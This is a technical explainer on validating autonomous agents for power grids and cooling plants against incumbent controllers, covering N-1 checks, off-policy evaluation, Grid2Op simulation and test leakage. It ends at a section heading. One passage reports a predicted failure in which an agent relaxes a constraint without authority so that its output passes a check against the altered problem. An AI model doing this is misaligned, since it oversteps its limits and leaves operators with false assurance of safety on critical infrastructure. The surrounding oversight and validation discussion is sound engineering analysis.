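# Validating autonomous infrastructure agents: historical-data simulation, controlled pilots and A/B tests against incumbent systems

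## What validating an infrastructure control agent has to show

An infrastructure control agent is software that chooses actions for a physical system, such as a power grid, a water network or a cooling plant, based on the system's measurements, with or without a human approving each action. Validation is the testing that engineers do before they let the agent run the system. Almost every such system already has an incumbent controller, usually a mixture of fixed rules, optimisation programs and trained operators, and most of validation is a comparison with it. The agent's owner needs good grounds for thinking that the agent would do the job better than the incumbent, without adding dangers that the incumbent avoids.

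Two features of infrastructure make this comparison difficult. An agent changes the system it controls, so records from when the incumbent was in control may not show the conditions the agent would face. The most important events, such as regional blackouts, are also so rare that the records contain very few of them, and a trial of a few months will probably include none.

### An agent that relieves an overloaded line

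Engineers call the physical system being controlled the "plant". Here the plant is an invented regional grid in which a city in the south draws 900 megawatts (MW) from power stations in the north. Line A carries 540 MW of that, although its limit is 500 MW, and several other lines carry the remaining 360 MW. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and automatic protection may disconnect it if nobody acts.

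One remedy is redispatch, in which the operator turns the northern stations down by 100 MW and a station near the city up by the same amount. Only 800 MW now has to travel south, and if line A still takes 60% of it, its load falls to 480 MW. If power from that station costs €30 more per megawatt-hour, redispatch costs €3,000 an hour. The other remedy is switching, in which the operator changes the connections inside a substation so that power divides differently among the lines. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a reference page from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how this reroutes power through underused lines. If line A now takes half of the 900 MW, its load drops to 450 MW, at almost no cost.

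*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) uses the same task to test agents. A human dispatcher watches the network in five-minute steps. The agent recommends a remedy, with its predicted effect and a confidence level, and the dispatcher accepts it, asks for an explanation or looks for an alternative.

The agent's policy is its mapping from measurements to actions. "If line A carries more than 500 MW, move 100 MW of generation south" is a policy, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* (2026), a review of the field, writes a policy as π(a_t | h_t), the probability that the agent picks action a_t at time t, given the history h_t of what it has observed and done. The incumbent also has a policy, even where part of it exists only as the habits of experienced staff.

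An agent operates in closed loop when its actions change the plant and therefore the data it receives next. If it switches the substation at noon, the flows at 12:05 reflect that action, and its next decision starts from a grid state that the incumbent might never have produced. An agent whose choices are only logged does not affect the plant. An advisory agent falls in between, because it closes the loop only when the dispatcher accepts a recommendation.

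This is one source of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the test data and those the agent meets in operation. Changes in the plant itself, such as a new solar farm, are another.

### The controllers already in place

A power grid's incumbent controller combines devices, programs and people working at different speeds. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes the layers at RTE, the French transmission operator. At the bottom, protection equipment in the substations acts within milliseconds as a last resort to protect equipment and people. Above it, controllers that each cover about ten substations correct problems within seconds. At the top, the control centre uses forecasts and optimisation to plan from minutes to days ahead and sets targets for the lower layers.

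Protection relays, the simplest part, measure quantities such as current and voltage and disconnect equipment when these cross preset thresholds. Many grids also have rule-based sequences of the form "if this line trips, turn that generator down". RTE's zonal controller is more elaborate and uses model predictive control, in which a program uses a model of the plant to compute the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the start of that sequence, and then computes again from fresh measurements. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* outlines an earlier RTE project, which planned for a local controller to send orders to a battery and power plants every five seconds. That controller had no forecasts, so the design left preventive action to a scheduler above it.

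Power grids already use closed-loop automation. *Projects for Digital Flexibilities to Optimize the Existing and Future Physical Infrastructure* (Ogasawara, Ohno and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in France and Japan that automatically cut renewable output when local lines are congested. Handing such decisions to a learned policy, or to a language model that plans its own steps, would be new.

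Human operators work to the N-1 requirement, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one component. (N-k is the harder case, in which k components are lost.) Much of their work is therefore preventive. *Operation strategies of battery energy storage systems* (2022) describes operators relieving lines before a failure could overload them, mostly from the control centre, by adjusting devices that steer power flow or by redispatch. Load shedding, or cutting off customers, is an emergency measure.

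The N-1 check changes which of the two remedies for line A is better. If line A fails, the other lines must carry all the power flowing south. Suppose that together they can carry 850 MW. They would have to carry 800 MW after redispatch and 900 MW after switching, so the grid would survive the failure only with redispatch. Both remedies keep line A itself safely under its limit, so an agent that considers only present flows and cost would choose switching every time. A real study repeats the calculation for every component.

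A fair test compares the agent with this whole arrangement, including the N-1 procedures. Beating a crude rule in a simulator is a much weaker result, since no operator runs a grid on that rule alone. The agent would also take over only part of the stack. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, keeps such agents out of the millisecond-to-second protection and frequency loops, where engineers need deterministic equipment they can test exhaustively. It places the agents' useful range at timescales of minutes to days.

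### Three claims that need different evidence

Saying that an agent "works" can mean that it does better than the incumbent on average, stays within limits at least as well, or does not make a rare disaster more likely. An agent can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Average performance is the easiest to measure. Tjhay and colleagues add up the reward, a numerical score for each time step, over a whole run, though an operator might add up costs instead. Ordinary days are good evidence of average performance because they make up nearly all of the average, and precision grows with the square root of their number. If the daily difference in cost between agent and incumbent has a standard deviation of €10,000 and the true saving is €2,000 a day, then 100 comparable days give a standard error of €1,000, small enough to begin to distinguish the saving from random variation. This assumes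 that the days are independent, which is optimistic because weather and demand persist from one day to the next.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) lists the conditions that grid operators must maintain at all times, not just on average: supply equals demand, flows stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the system remains stable under credible failures. To show that an agent respects limits, a validation must record the size and duration of every breach, because a line can tolerate a short overload within its emergency rating but not a long one. It must also include an N-1 calculation at each step, which checks whether the system would stay within limits if any one component failed. In the example, a count of actual overloads would find none for the switching agent.

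The record has to cover every state the system passes through, as well as the final one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a series of switching operations can violate limits partway through and still end in a state that satisfies N-1. They also predict a failure specific to agents that formulate their own optimisation problems. When such an agent finds no solution, it may relax a constraint without authority, and its answer will then pass a check against the altered problem. So far this is a prediction about systems that mostly run on simulators, but it is a good reason to keep the list of limits where the agent cannot edit it.

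To show that an agent performs at least as well as the incumbent, testers must rule out a breach rate that exceeds the incumbent's by more than a margin fixed in advance. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because breaches are uncommon under a competent incumbent, and almost any two controllers will show no significant difference in a short trial with only two or three breaches.

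Disasters are usually too rare to measure an agent's failure rate directly. In a simulator, Tjhay and colleagues can count how many steps an agent survives before the grid fails, and they keep that count separate from the reward. On a real grid, suppose the incumbent suffers a regional blackout once in 20 years on average, and blackouts strike independently at a constant rate. An agent with the same rate has a probability of e^(−T/20) of getting through T years without one, which falls to 5% only after about 60 years. It would therefore take about 60 years without a blackout to show, at 95% confidence, that the agent is no worse. Running the agent in several regions shortens the wait, but by less than the number of regions suggests, because they share weather, equipment and now the same software.

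Evidence about disasters has to come from emergencies that testers construct, limits on what the agent can physically do, and drills, rather than from uneventful service. Zhang and colleagues write that "autonomy is earned under normal conditions but must be redeemed under rare ones." They would grant an agent more authority based on how it behaves in rare conditions, not on how many hours it has run. They also want operators to disconnect the agent periodically and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in time. Those skills fade without practice, and the agent's performance figures would not show it. An agent that had never chosen a bad action could therefore still make a blackout worse, because the staff would be less able to take over.

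A good average can even be a warning sign, because an agent can save money on a grid by running it with less spare capacity, which the grid needs to withstand the loss of a line. Evaluators should find out where a large saving came from before counting it in the agent's favour.

### The usual order of tests

Developers and operators usually begin with tests that cannot hurt the plant and give the agent real control only later.

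| Step | What the testers do | What is at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded data | Score the agent's choices against logs from the incumbent's time in control | Nothing physical; a misleading score may send a poor agent onward |
| Simulation | Let the agent act on a software model of the plant | Nothing physical; errors in the model may hide errors in the agent |
| Shadow operation | Feed the agent live data and log its choices while the incumbent keeps control | Data security and some staff attention |
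| Controlled pilot | Let the agent act within set bounds of place, time and authority, with a way back to the incumbent | Equipment and customers within the bounds, and possibly their neighbours |
| A/B test | Compare periods or sites under the agent with others under the incumbent | The same, for longer, plus the handovers between controllers |
| Wider use | Extend the agent's territory and authority, and keep monitoring it | The whole system, in emergencies that no earlier step included |

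The order is a convention, and real projects depart from it. A pilot may contain the A/B test, and a failure at any step can send the agent back to the simulator. An agent that has passed a step may also need to be tested again. Zhang and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting, like the threshold on a protection relay, on a scale from A0 (no agent) to A5 (supervised operation). They would revalidate the setting whenever the agent's memory or tools change, because the agent in service is then no longer the one that passed the test. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) adds that, in critical infrastructure generally, more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

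### How much authority grid agents have in late 2026

AI agents on transmission grids mostly advise. The January 2026 review *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Smart Grids* found that most AI in power systems did forecasting, classification or advisory work, while conventional controllers made the final decisions. Newer tools are more capable but mostly keep this division of work.

The Electric Power Research Institute's (EPRI) *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents an assistant that answers operators' questions about alarms and has recently gained "basic suggested actions". A second EPRI tool uses a team of agents to run grid studies after an engineer has approved the scope. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) shows a control-room assistant that offers to rerun a power-flow calculation or redispatch generation, then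 waits for the operator to answer yes or no. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a vendor's account of a 2026 industry panel, describes agents that the California grid operator uses daily to review outage requests, though human reviewers make the final decision.

Research prototypes follow a similar pattern. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a set of AI agents for analysing the grid. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (September 2026) builds human approval of actions with side effects into its software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents its system as a first step towards agent-run studies at a transmission operator, and interprets the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight. As of August, Zhang and colleagues knew of only a few energy prototypes that plan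 and act in a full loop, and those acted on a simulator.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. But in October Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, found that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs were limiting broader use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A utility that cannot do this would struggle to validate an agent before letting it operate a switch.

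Closed-loop control by learned agents is more common in cooling plants and other contained systems than on transmission grids, mostly for physical reasons. A chiller installation has a modest number of settings and a clear boundary. A poor choice usually warms the water or air over minutes, leaving time for the conventional controller to take over again, whereas a bad switching action on a grid can overload the next line almost at once.

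## Scoring an agent on recorded operating data

Grid and plant operators keep years of measurements, along with the actions that their staff and controllers took. Testing an agent on these records takes few resources, because a program only has to show the agent the measurements from each moment and log its choice. It is harder to work out what would have happened if the operator had acted on that choice.

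In the example of line A, suppose the record shows 540 MW at noon, a redispatch of 100 MW, and 480 MW at 12:05, but the agent would have switched the substation instead. The record does not show what the flow would have been after switching, so a tester who moves on to 12:05 gives the agent a reading that resulted from the redispatch. The record also omits what the agent's choices would have cost and any overloads they would have caused. Testers can still use simple replay to measure how often the agent and the incumbent agree, and to catch crude faults such as commands that the equipment cannot carry out.

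### Inputs that the agent cannot influence

Part of the record stays valid whoever is in control. The weather does not depend on how an operator runs the grid, and on most days neither does the city's demand. The flow on line A does. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, build a method on this distinction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.) They divide the state of a system into exogenous inputs ξ_t, which evolve independently of the agent's actions, and an endogenous state x_t, which the actions change:

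x_(t+1) = f(x_t, a_t, ξ_t)

If engineers know f and the cost of each step, only future inputs are uncertain. A tester can then score the agent by running the recorded inputs through f with the agent's actions in place of the incumbent's. The same method can score any policy, whichever controller was running when the data was recorded. Sinclair and colleagues apply it to a cloud provider that assigns virtual machines to servers, where the choice of server does not change which requests arrive next.

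On a grid, f includes the power-flow equations, which engineers know well. For cooling, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the heat dynamics of a server room exceptionally hard to simulate faithfully. They treat two inputs as external: the servers' power use and the temperature of the water entering the air-cooling units. This works for an agent that controls only those units. An agent that also ran the chillers would set the water temperature, so the recorded temperatures would no longer be safe to replay. Demand can also stop being external if the agent may cut customers off or send them price signals.

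*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule matters when the agent's actions cannot change the data. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards and penalties using only a fixed dataset. The dataset in this study held 4,507 simulated half-second episodes on a small grid, and at each step the agent could wait or disconnect one of 15 lines. If it disconnected a line, the next measurements it received still came from a grid with that line connected.

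When every step was scored, the default agent tripped needlessly in only 2.05% of the steps where it should have waited. But a real relay's first trip determines the outcome. When Oelhaf and colleagues counted only the first trip in each episode, the same agent disconnected a healthy line in 8 of the 11 test episodes that had no fault. First-trip scoring also changed the ranking of agents. The agent with the best step-by-step score picked the right line first in 92% of fault episodes, compared with 98% for the default agent. First-trip scoring is also the fairer use of the recording. An agent changes nothing until it trips, so the recorded measurements up to that point are the ones it would have seen.

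### Reweighting the days on which agent and incumbent agree

Where nobody knows f well enough, testers can turn to off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how another would perform. Jiang and Li (2015) set out the main estimators in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

The basic one, importance sampling, relies on days when the incumbent happened to act as the agent would have. It gives those days extra weight, so that they stand in for the rest. Let π_I(a_t | s_t) be the probability that the incumbent takes action a_t in state s_t, and π_A(a_t | s_t) the same probability for the agent. Hour t gets the ratio

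ρ_t = π_A(a_t | s_t) / π_I(a_t | s_t)

and a whole day gets the product w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_24. If day i cost C_i, the estimate of the agent's daily cost from n days is

V_IS = (1/n) Σ w_i C_i

Suppose the agent's choice each hour is deterministic, and the incumbent makes the same choice with probability 0.8. An hour of agreement has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25. An hour of disagreement has a ratio of zero, which makes the whole day's weight zero. The chance that they agree in all 24 hours is 0.8^24, about 0.5%, so 1,000 recorded days yield about five usable ones, each with a weight of 212.

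The estimate is unbiased as long as the incumbent had some chance of taking every action the agent would take. Over many such sets of records, it would then average out to the true cost. Any single estimate can still be far off. If days under the agent would cost €50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of €10,000, the standard error is about €23,000, mainly because the number of matching days, five here, could easily have been three or seven.

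Weighted importance sampling removes most of that problem by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of days:

V_WIS = Σ w_i C_i / Σ w_i

This introduces a bias that shrinks as records accumulate, and it cuts the standard error to roughly €4,600. That is still more than twice the €2,000 a day that the agent in the earlier example saved. Reducing the standard error to €1,000 would take about 58 years of records.

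A step-wise version gets more out of the same data by weighting each hour's cost only by the ratios up to that hour. The first hour's cost then draws on 800 of the 1,000 days, the twelfth hour's on 69, and the last hour's on five. Even so, Jiang and Li note that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the number of decisions. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and it needs to agree with the incumbent almost all the time before any days match:

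| Chance of agreement at each decision | Matching days per 1,000, hourly decisions | Matching days per 1,000, five-minute decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5 | effectively none |
| 95% | 292 | effectively none |
| 99% | 786 | 55 |
| 99.9% | 976 | 750 |

An agent in the bottom row is easy to evaluate because it hardly differs from the incumbent, but for the same reason it offers little improvement.

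Testers should also report the effective sample size, because "1,000 days of data" sounds like plenty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula (Σw)² / Σw², which comes to about five here. A wide confidence interval is another warning. If daily costs can range from zero to €100,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a strict bound, gives a 95% interval of about ±€900,000 around V_IS. Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead, but a normal approximation is hard to defend with five matching days.

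The calculation also assumes that the 0.8 reflects chance. An operator might agree with the agent in 80% of hours because the two always agree when the grid is calm and never when it is strained. The record would then contain no results from the agent's choices under strain. Human operators also do not record the probabilities of their choices, so testers have to estimate them. If an operator redispatched after a phone call missing from the log, the hours with redispatch differ from the others in ways that weighting cannot correct.

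### Fitting a model, and correcting it with real outcomes

Another approach is to fit a model to the records and evaluate the agent against the model. From the recorded data the tester estimates what each action costs and what state it leads to, then works backwards from the end of the day:

Q(s_t, a) = expected cost of action a in hour t + expected V(s_(t+1))

V(s_t) = Σ_a π_A(a | s_t) Q(s_t, a)

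V is zero after the last hour, and the estimate is the average of V(s_1) over the recorded starting states. A variant called fitted Q evaluation fits Q directly, without a model of the plant.

The estimate has low variance because it uses every recorded hour, including those when the incumbent and the agent chose different actions. Its bias can be large because the model has to extrapolate to actions the incumbent seldom took. Jiang and Li's main objection is that the size of this bias is generally hard to determine from the data.

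The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and corrects it wherever the record contains a relevant outcome. With hats marking the fitted quantities, it is

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t [c_t + D_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

where c_t is the recorded cost in hour t and D is zero after the last hour. The term in brackets is the amount by which the model was wrong about the action that the incumbent took.

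For example, suppose switching the substation costs €40 an hour in extra losses and wear, but the model predicts €30. The incumbent switches 80% of the time and the agent always does, so ρ is 1/0.8 = 1.25 when the incumbent switched and zero when it did not. The estimate is 30 + 1.25 × (40 − 30) = €42.50 in the first case and €30 in the second. The average is 0.8 × 42.50 + 0.2 × 30 = €40, which matches the actual cost even though the model's prediction was too low. Importance sampling alone also averages €40, but its individual estimates are €50 and zero. A worse model that predicted €10 would still give the right average, but the individual estimates would vary more than with the €30 prediction.

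If the tester knows the incumbent's probabilities, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased even with a poor model, and a good model makes it much less variable than importance sampling. If the tester has to estimate the probabilities, the estimate still converges to the true value if either the probabilities or the model is correctly specified. The method reduces only the variance that comes from the incumbent's choice of actions. Variance from random demand and plant behaviour remains, and the ratios still multiply from hour to hour.

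### Incumbents that never vary

All this assumes that the incumbent sometimes acts differently in the same situation. A rule such as "above 500 MW, redispatch 100 MW" always produces the same action in the same state. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers chemical and other process plants, says that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way.

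If the agent disagrees with such a controller at least once a day, every recorded day gets a weight of zero. Importance sampling then estimates the agent's cost as €0, and the weighted version divides zero by zero. The doubly robust estimator returns a plausible figure, but if the agent is also deterministic, that figure consists of the recorded costs up to the first disagreement and the model's predictions from then on. The recorded data therefore can't correct the model's errors after the agent departs from the controller, which is where the tester needs the correction. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), on systems that rank items for users, also finds that existing estimators "fail drastically" on data recorded under a deterministic policy.

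The recorded data lack coverage, meaning that they don't contain all the states and actions that the new agent would produce. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that estimating the value of one policy requires coverage only along the path that policy would follow. But an agent worth testing differs from the incumbent somewhere, and if the incumbent is deterministic, the data contain no examples of the new agent's action at that step. Oelhaf and colleagues had a similar problem during training. They changed the penalty for a needless trip from 100 to 10 and then to 200, but the resulting agent was identical each time because the sampled data contained no needless trips.

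The number of visits to each state in the records is also an unreliable measure of coverage. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs a system that visits every hidden state often in the recorded data, but the number of recorded runs needed to evaluate a policy still grows as (3/2)^H, where H is the number of decisions. For 24 decisions, that factor is about 17,000. This is a worst-case result that applies when the incumbent's choices depend on its own history. Many real controllers have that property, such as any that must wait two hours before restarting a chiller.

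One remedy is to vary the incumbent system's actions on purpose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out which action probabilities give the most accurate later estimate for recommendation systems. Real users get the randomised choices, however, and the firm may not yet know which policies it will want to test. A cooling plant could randomly shift a setpoint (the target value for a piece of equipment) by half a degree at little risk, but a transmission operator is unlikely to reconfigure substations at random. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) instead uses data from other domains where the missing actions did occur. For a grid, that data could come from a neighbouring region whose operators do switch substations, though its lines and loads would differ.

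Testers can also limit the evaluation to actions within or near the recorded range. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace the agent's policy with one that stays within that range, but notes that this no longer evaluates the original policy. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) considers only small changes to the recorded settings, for a similar reason. It replays a year of cooling data through a fitted model and estimates how much energy a slightly different water temperature or flow would have saved in each ten-minute interval. Larger changes, or a long run of small ones, could take the plant into conditions missing from the data used to fit the model.

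Evaluators can instead report a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that outcomes change smoothly and compute upper and lower bounds on a policy's value. Suppose a plant has only ever run with chilled water at up to 7°C, and running it at 7°C costs €100 an hour. If engineers are confident that a one-degree change never alters the hourly cost by more than €10, they can put the cost at 9°C between €80 and €120. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it depends on the €10 limit, which the records cannot confirm beyond 7°C. The method also suits temperatures better than power grids, where a small increase in flow can trip a relay and there may be no sensible way to measure the distance between two substation layouts.

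### Prediction models that ignored the actions

A cooling project run by DeepMind and Google with Trane, a building-equipment company, shows how a deterministic incumbent affects a model trained on its data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes the agent, which was built for the chiller plants of a university and a mixed commercial building. The agent used neural networks to predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow each possible action, and used those predictions to choose an action. The team had no accurate simulator and less than a year of data from the incumbent, a rule-based controller that had never changed many of the settings.

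The models trained on these data had low prediction error, but their predictions often did not change when Luo and colleagues varied only the action inputs. If the incumbent always runs the same number of pumps at a given load, a model can accurately predict energy use on every recorded day from the load alone. Such a model is useless for choosing actions, since it predicts the same result whatever the agent does. Held-out data from the same incumbent would not expose the fault, because they contain the same pattern.

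Luo and colleagues therefore built a separate set of tests. They worked with heating and cooling experts and analysed the historical data to determine how the plant should respond to particular changes. For example, they compared periods with similar outdoor conditions and found that two chillers used more power than one at a load of around 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons. They then turned each relationship into a unit test, a small automatic check of one behaviour. Each test takes a recorded data point, changes one action, such as going from two chillers to one or moving the water setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit, and compares the change in the prediction with the expected change.

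They ended up with a few dozen relationships and too many individual tests to inspect by hand, so they combined them into one score:

score = average over relationships and data points of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score, where lower is better, became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and used different sets of inputs for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to capture some relationships, including the effect of the condenser-water pumps, which use a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from periods when the agent itself was in control and had tried varied actions, and discarded about ten times as much data from the incumbent.

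The agent later saved energy in live trials, but the trials were too short to test each measure separately, so they do not show how much the unit tests contributed. The unit tests cover only relationships the engineers already knew and check one change at a time, so an agent could pass them all and still fail under an unusual combination of settings. They are most useful for rejecting bad models with little effort.

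Low prediction error is a poor guide to good control in other fields too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites a comparison of six versions of a robot policy. Error in predicting recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.31 with real-world success, compared with 0.92 for tests in a visually matched simulator. In semiconductor manufacturing, *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) found only a weak relationship between training error and a policy's performance in a factory simulator.

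### Keeping the future out of the test

Every method so far needs test data that was not used to build the agent or the model, a rule Jiang and Li state for their estimators. Assigning five-minute operating readings to training and test sets at random may not be enough, because the 12:00 reading may land in one set and the almost identical 12:05 reading in the other. A model can then do well by memorising neighbouring readings.

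Splitting the data by time avoids this. A tester with four years of data might fit on the first two, tune on the third and score on the fourth, leaving gaps of a few days so that no spell of weather spans a boundary. Whole years are better than months because a plant behaves differently in summer and winter. Plants also change over time. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency as deposits build up and recover it once they are cleaned, and sensors whose readings jump after recalibration. If a cleaning falls between the incumbent's records and the agent's test period, the recovered efficiency can look like a saving made by the agent.

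Engineers can also leak future information to the agent when they prepare the data. Oelhaf and colleagues needed a reference current for each measuring point and used the highest value seen so far, because the highest value in the whole episode would have revealed a fault before it happened. More commonly, a test gives the agent the recorded weather when it would have only a forecast in operation, or meter readings that someone corrected a week later. Sinclair and colleagues deliberately use future inputs to compute the best possible decisions in hindsight as a training aid, but they stress that no real controller could use those inputs. If an agent performs almost as well as the best decisions in hindsight over a test period, testers should look for a leak.

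Repeated tuning on one test period is harder to spot, since each run may be valid on its own. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of an agent and measures each one's daily saving with a standard error of €1,000. If the errors are independent, the top-scoring version will appear to save about €1,900 a day more than it really does. In practice, versions tested on the same days share much of their error, which reduces this overstatement but does not remove it. Teams usually guard against it by setting aside a final test period, using it once, and reporting how many versions they tried beforehand. Oelhaf and colleagues settled on their first-trip measure before computing the results and did not use test scores to choose when to stop training. They tried one more setting after seeing the first results and reported it separately as exploratory.

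### Estimates compared with live results

The best way to check off-policy evaluation would be to estimate an agent's performance from records, then run the agent and compare the results. Such comparisons appear to be missing from the published work on energy systems and industrial plants. The 2025 process-systems survey calls off-policy evaluation "underexplored" in its field and says the methods need further progress before engineers can use them robustly. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that many papers described as "real-world" give only results from simulators or historical data.

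The recent cooling studies each report either an estimated saving or a measured one, but not both. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* estimates savings without intervening in the live system. Zhan and colleagues trained an agent on a narrow set of records from conventional controllers and then ran it for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre, where it improved cooling efficiency by 14% to 21%. Their result shows that an agent can learn something useful from limited data, but not how well a score from those records would have predicted the improvement.

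*Physical AI* describes a test of 15 robot-grasping models in which a score computed from recorded data ranked the models in nearly the same order as their real success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But those success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and it is much easier to tell a good policy from a terrible one than to detect a saving of a few percent over a competent incumbent.

In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) come closest to a full comparison of simulated and real results, using two deployments of new ordering policies at Amazon's warehouses. One covered about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 for three months. The team replayed recorded demand, prices and delivery times, which they treat as unaffected by the orders, and calculated the orders and stock that the new policy would have produced.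 The simulated total volume arriving at the warehouses was within about 13% of the real figure in the first deployment and 12% in the second. These errors are for one week at a time, starting from the real stock levels and using the demand that actually occurred, so forecasting in advance would be harder.

Wang and colleagues also trained two versions of a forecasting model, one on simulated data for the new policy and one on real data from earlier policies. Although the simulated data were imperfect, the version trained on them was more accurate in both deployments, by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first and 12 to 19 in the second.

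The errors were much larger for individual products. Real orders were on average about 70% of the simulated size, and the simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in the real ones. Stock levels and sales matched far better. The total may be enough for a warehouse planner, since errors on different products partly cancel. Errors on a grid do not cancel in the same way, so an estimate could be close on a day's total cost and still miss an overload on line A, which is enough to start a blackout.

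## Running the agent in a simulator built from historical data

Unlike replay, a simulator calculates the readings that would follow the agent's own actions. If the agent switches the substation at noon, the simulator takes the demand recorded for 12:05, applies it to the grid in its new layout and calculates the flow on line A. The agent uses that flow to choose its next action, and the process repeats for a simulated week or month. The records supply only the external inputs. The model calculates everything else, including how the plant behaves in states that the incumbent never produced.

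### One five-minute step in Grid2Op

Much of the research on grid agents uses Grid2Op, an open-source framework from RTE. The AI4REALNET (2026) project, for instance, runs it behind an interface for human operators. An episode in Grid2Op is a continuous run of grid states at five-minute intervals (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

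Each step starts with a new row of input data, which gives the active and reactive power every customer draws, the power every generator plans to produce, and the voltage each generator should hold. (Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work, but it still heats the lines.) The Grid2Op documentation describes these data as what would happen on a "copper plate", a grid whose lines have no limits. Supply and demand balance in every row, but the real lines may be unable to carry the resulting power flows.

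The agent can then connect or disconnect a line, or move equipment between busbars, the shared conductors inside a substation. Moving equipment is the switching remedy for line A. The agent can also redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar output, or charge and discharge batteries. Grid2Op ends the episode if the generators cannot change their output fast enough to comply. Scheduled maintenance and simulated faults may also disconnect lines.

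Next, a power-flow solver computes the voltages and the flow on every line from the demand, generation and connections. If the solver finds no solution, the episode ends. Otherwise Grid2Op imitates the protection equipment by disconnecting any line whose current is far above its limit or has been above it for too long. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) allows three consecutive steps of overload, or 15 minutes. Losing a line pushes its power onto the others, so Grid2Op runs the solver again and repeats the check until no more lines trip. A whole cascade can therefore happen within one five-minute step.

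Finally, Grid2Op calculates a reward and shows the agent the new state, but not the future rows of data. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, use the reward

R = 1.0 × R_survive + 0.5 × R_overload + 0.5 × R_cost

The first term is a constant for every step completed. The second penalises overloads and lost lines and rewards spare capacity, and the third penalises redispatch and energy losses. The episode ends early if any demand goes unmet, and otherwise continues to the end of the data. Many studies report only survival, the fraction of steps the agent completes.

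### Recorded and synthetic inputs

In the public Grid2Op benchmarks, very little of the input is recorded data. The program ChroniX2Grid produces realistic but synthetic data on demand and power generation, a probabilistic model produces the faults, and most of the networks are standard research cases. Researchers can therefore simulate as many years as they want without revealing a real grid's weak points, but the data contain only the kinds of weather, demand and failure that someone programmed into these models.

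In *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the transmission task applies real British demand profiles to a standard 118-node test network, so the demand data come from a different network than the one being simulated. The data-centre task uses recorded Google workloads.

An operator validating its own agent would load its own network model and records, which Grid2Op allows because it can call industrial power-flow simulators. The right input for generation is the schedule the generators would have followed without redispatch. If the incumbent redispatched 100 MW at noon, the metered output for 12:05 already includes that correction, and a simulator using that output would give the agent a problem the incumbent had already partly solved.

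### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

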